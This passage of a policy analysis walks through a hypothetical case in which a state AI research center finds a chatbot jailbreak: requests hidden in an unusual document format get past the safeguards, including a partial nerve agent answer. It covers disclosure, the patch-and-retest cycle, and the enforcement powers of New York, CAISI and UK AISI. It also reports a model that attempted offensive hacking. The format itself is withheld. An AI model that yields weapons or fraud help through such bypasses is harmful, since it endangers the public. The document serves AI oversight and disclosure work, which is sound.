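Imagine that in March 2027 the center is testing whether a large developer's chatbot helps with fraud. The researchers find that requests hidden in an odd document format get past the chatbot's safeguards 46 times out of 50. One researcher tries the format with a question about a nerve agent, and the chatbot begins to describe how to make it. The researchers stop there because none of them is a weapons chemist and more answers would only create more dangerous text.

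They save the transcripts and record the model version, and colleagues on another campus repeat the fraud test from a different account. The next day they send everything to the developer's security team through an encrypted channel and announce that they will publish in 90 days. They also tell DIGIT which model failed and how seriously, but leave out the format. If they told DIGIT only after the repair, the state would be the last to hear of a danger its own center had found. They also offer the nerve agent transcript to CAISSI, which can ask a specialist from another department whether the instructions would work.

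DIGIT cannot order the developer to repair the chatbot or withdraw it. The developer does not have to file an incident report, because the failure has not hurt anyone or damaged anything, and the model has not deceived its developer. DIGIT can ask the developer questions and compare the finding with the developer's safety framework.

Four days later the developer blocks the format. The researchers write 50 variations, and 9 of them still work. After a second repair, none of 50 new variations works, but the true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The researchers also try the format on other companies' chatbots and warn any developer whose model is vulnerable.

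The RAISE Act does not require safeguards that always work, so whether Attorney General Letitia James can sue depends mostly on what the developer promised.

| What the evidence shows | What the state can do |
|---|---|
| The developer promised to test this kind of attack before release and skipped the test | Sue it for breaking its framework |
| The developer falsely claimed that its model could not help with chemical weapons | Sue over the statement, though the developer may argue good faith |
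| The developer followed a vaguely worded framework and made no false claim | Publish the finding and ask for a repair |
| The model fails only on fraud, and the developer advertised protection against fraud | Consider a case under the state's general law against deceptive business practices |
| A state agency uses the chatbot, and its contract requires working safeguards | Demand a repair or end the contract |

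Even in the first two cases, the center's transcripts would prove only that the safeguards failed. James would need the company's internal records to learn what it had tested or known, and her office could subpoena them. The researchers might have to testify, and the developer's lawyers would examine their funding and methods. A lawsuit would also confirm other developers' fears about the center's tie to a regulator.

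On the ninetieth day, the center publishes the failure rates, the model version, the repair dates and the developer's reply, but leaves out the format and the nerve agent answer. If the developer has not repaired the chatbot by then, the center can still publish the same kind of report and let customers decide whether to keep using the chatbot.

### The same failure at CAISSI and AISI

CAISI might find this failure before release if the developer had given it early access. It would tell the developer privately, which can get a flaw fixed quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day.

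CAISI has no power to punish the developer. It could pass its evidence to the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive claims, but developers might then stop giving it unreleased models. Under its recent practice, it probably would not publish a report on the failure of an American chatbot, though it might well publish one on a Chinese chatbot. On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI publicly reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. That report gave the American public a clearer warning about Kimi K3 than it has received about the chatbots most Americans use.

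AISI would probably handle the repair in much the same way, and it could also brief ministers and British security agencies. With access to the developer's filters and monitoring, it might be able to explain why the format worked, while the New York researchers could see only that it did. AISI could later publish the general method in a research paper, possibly without naming the product. If the developer refused to repair the chatbot, AISI could not fine the company either, and a minister who wanted to force a repair would have to find a regulator with the power to act.
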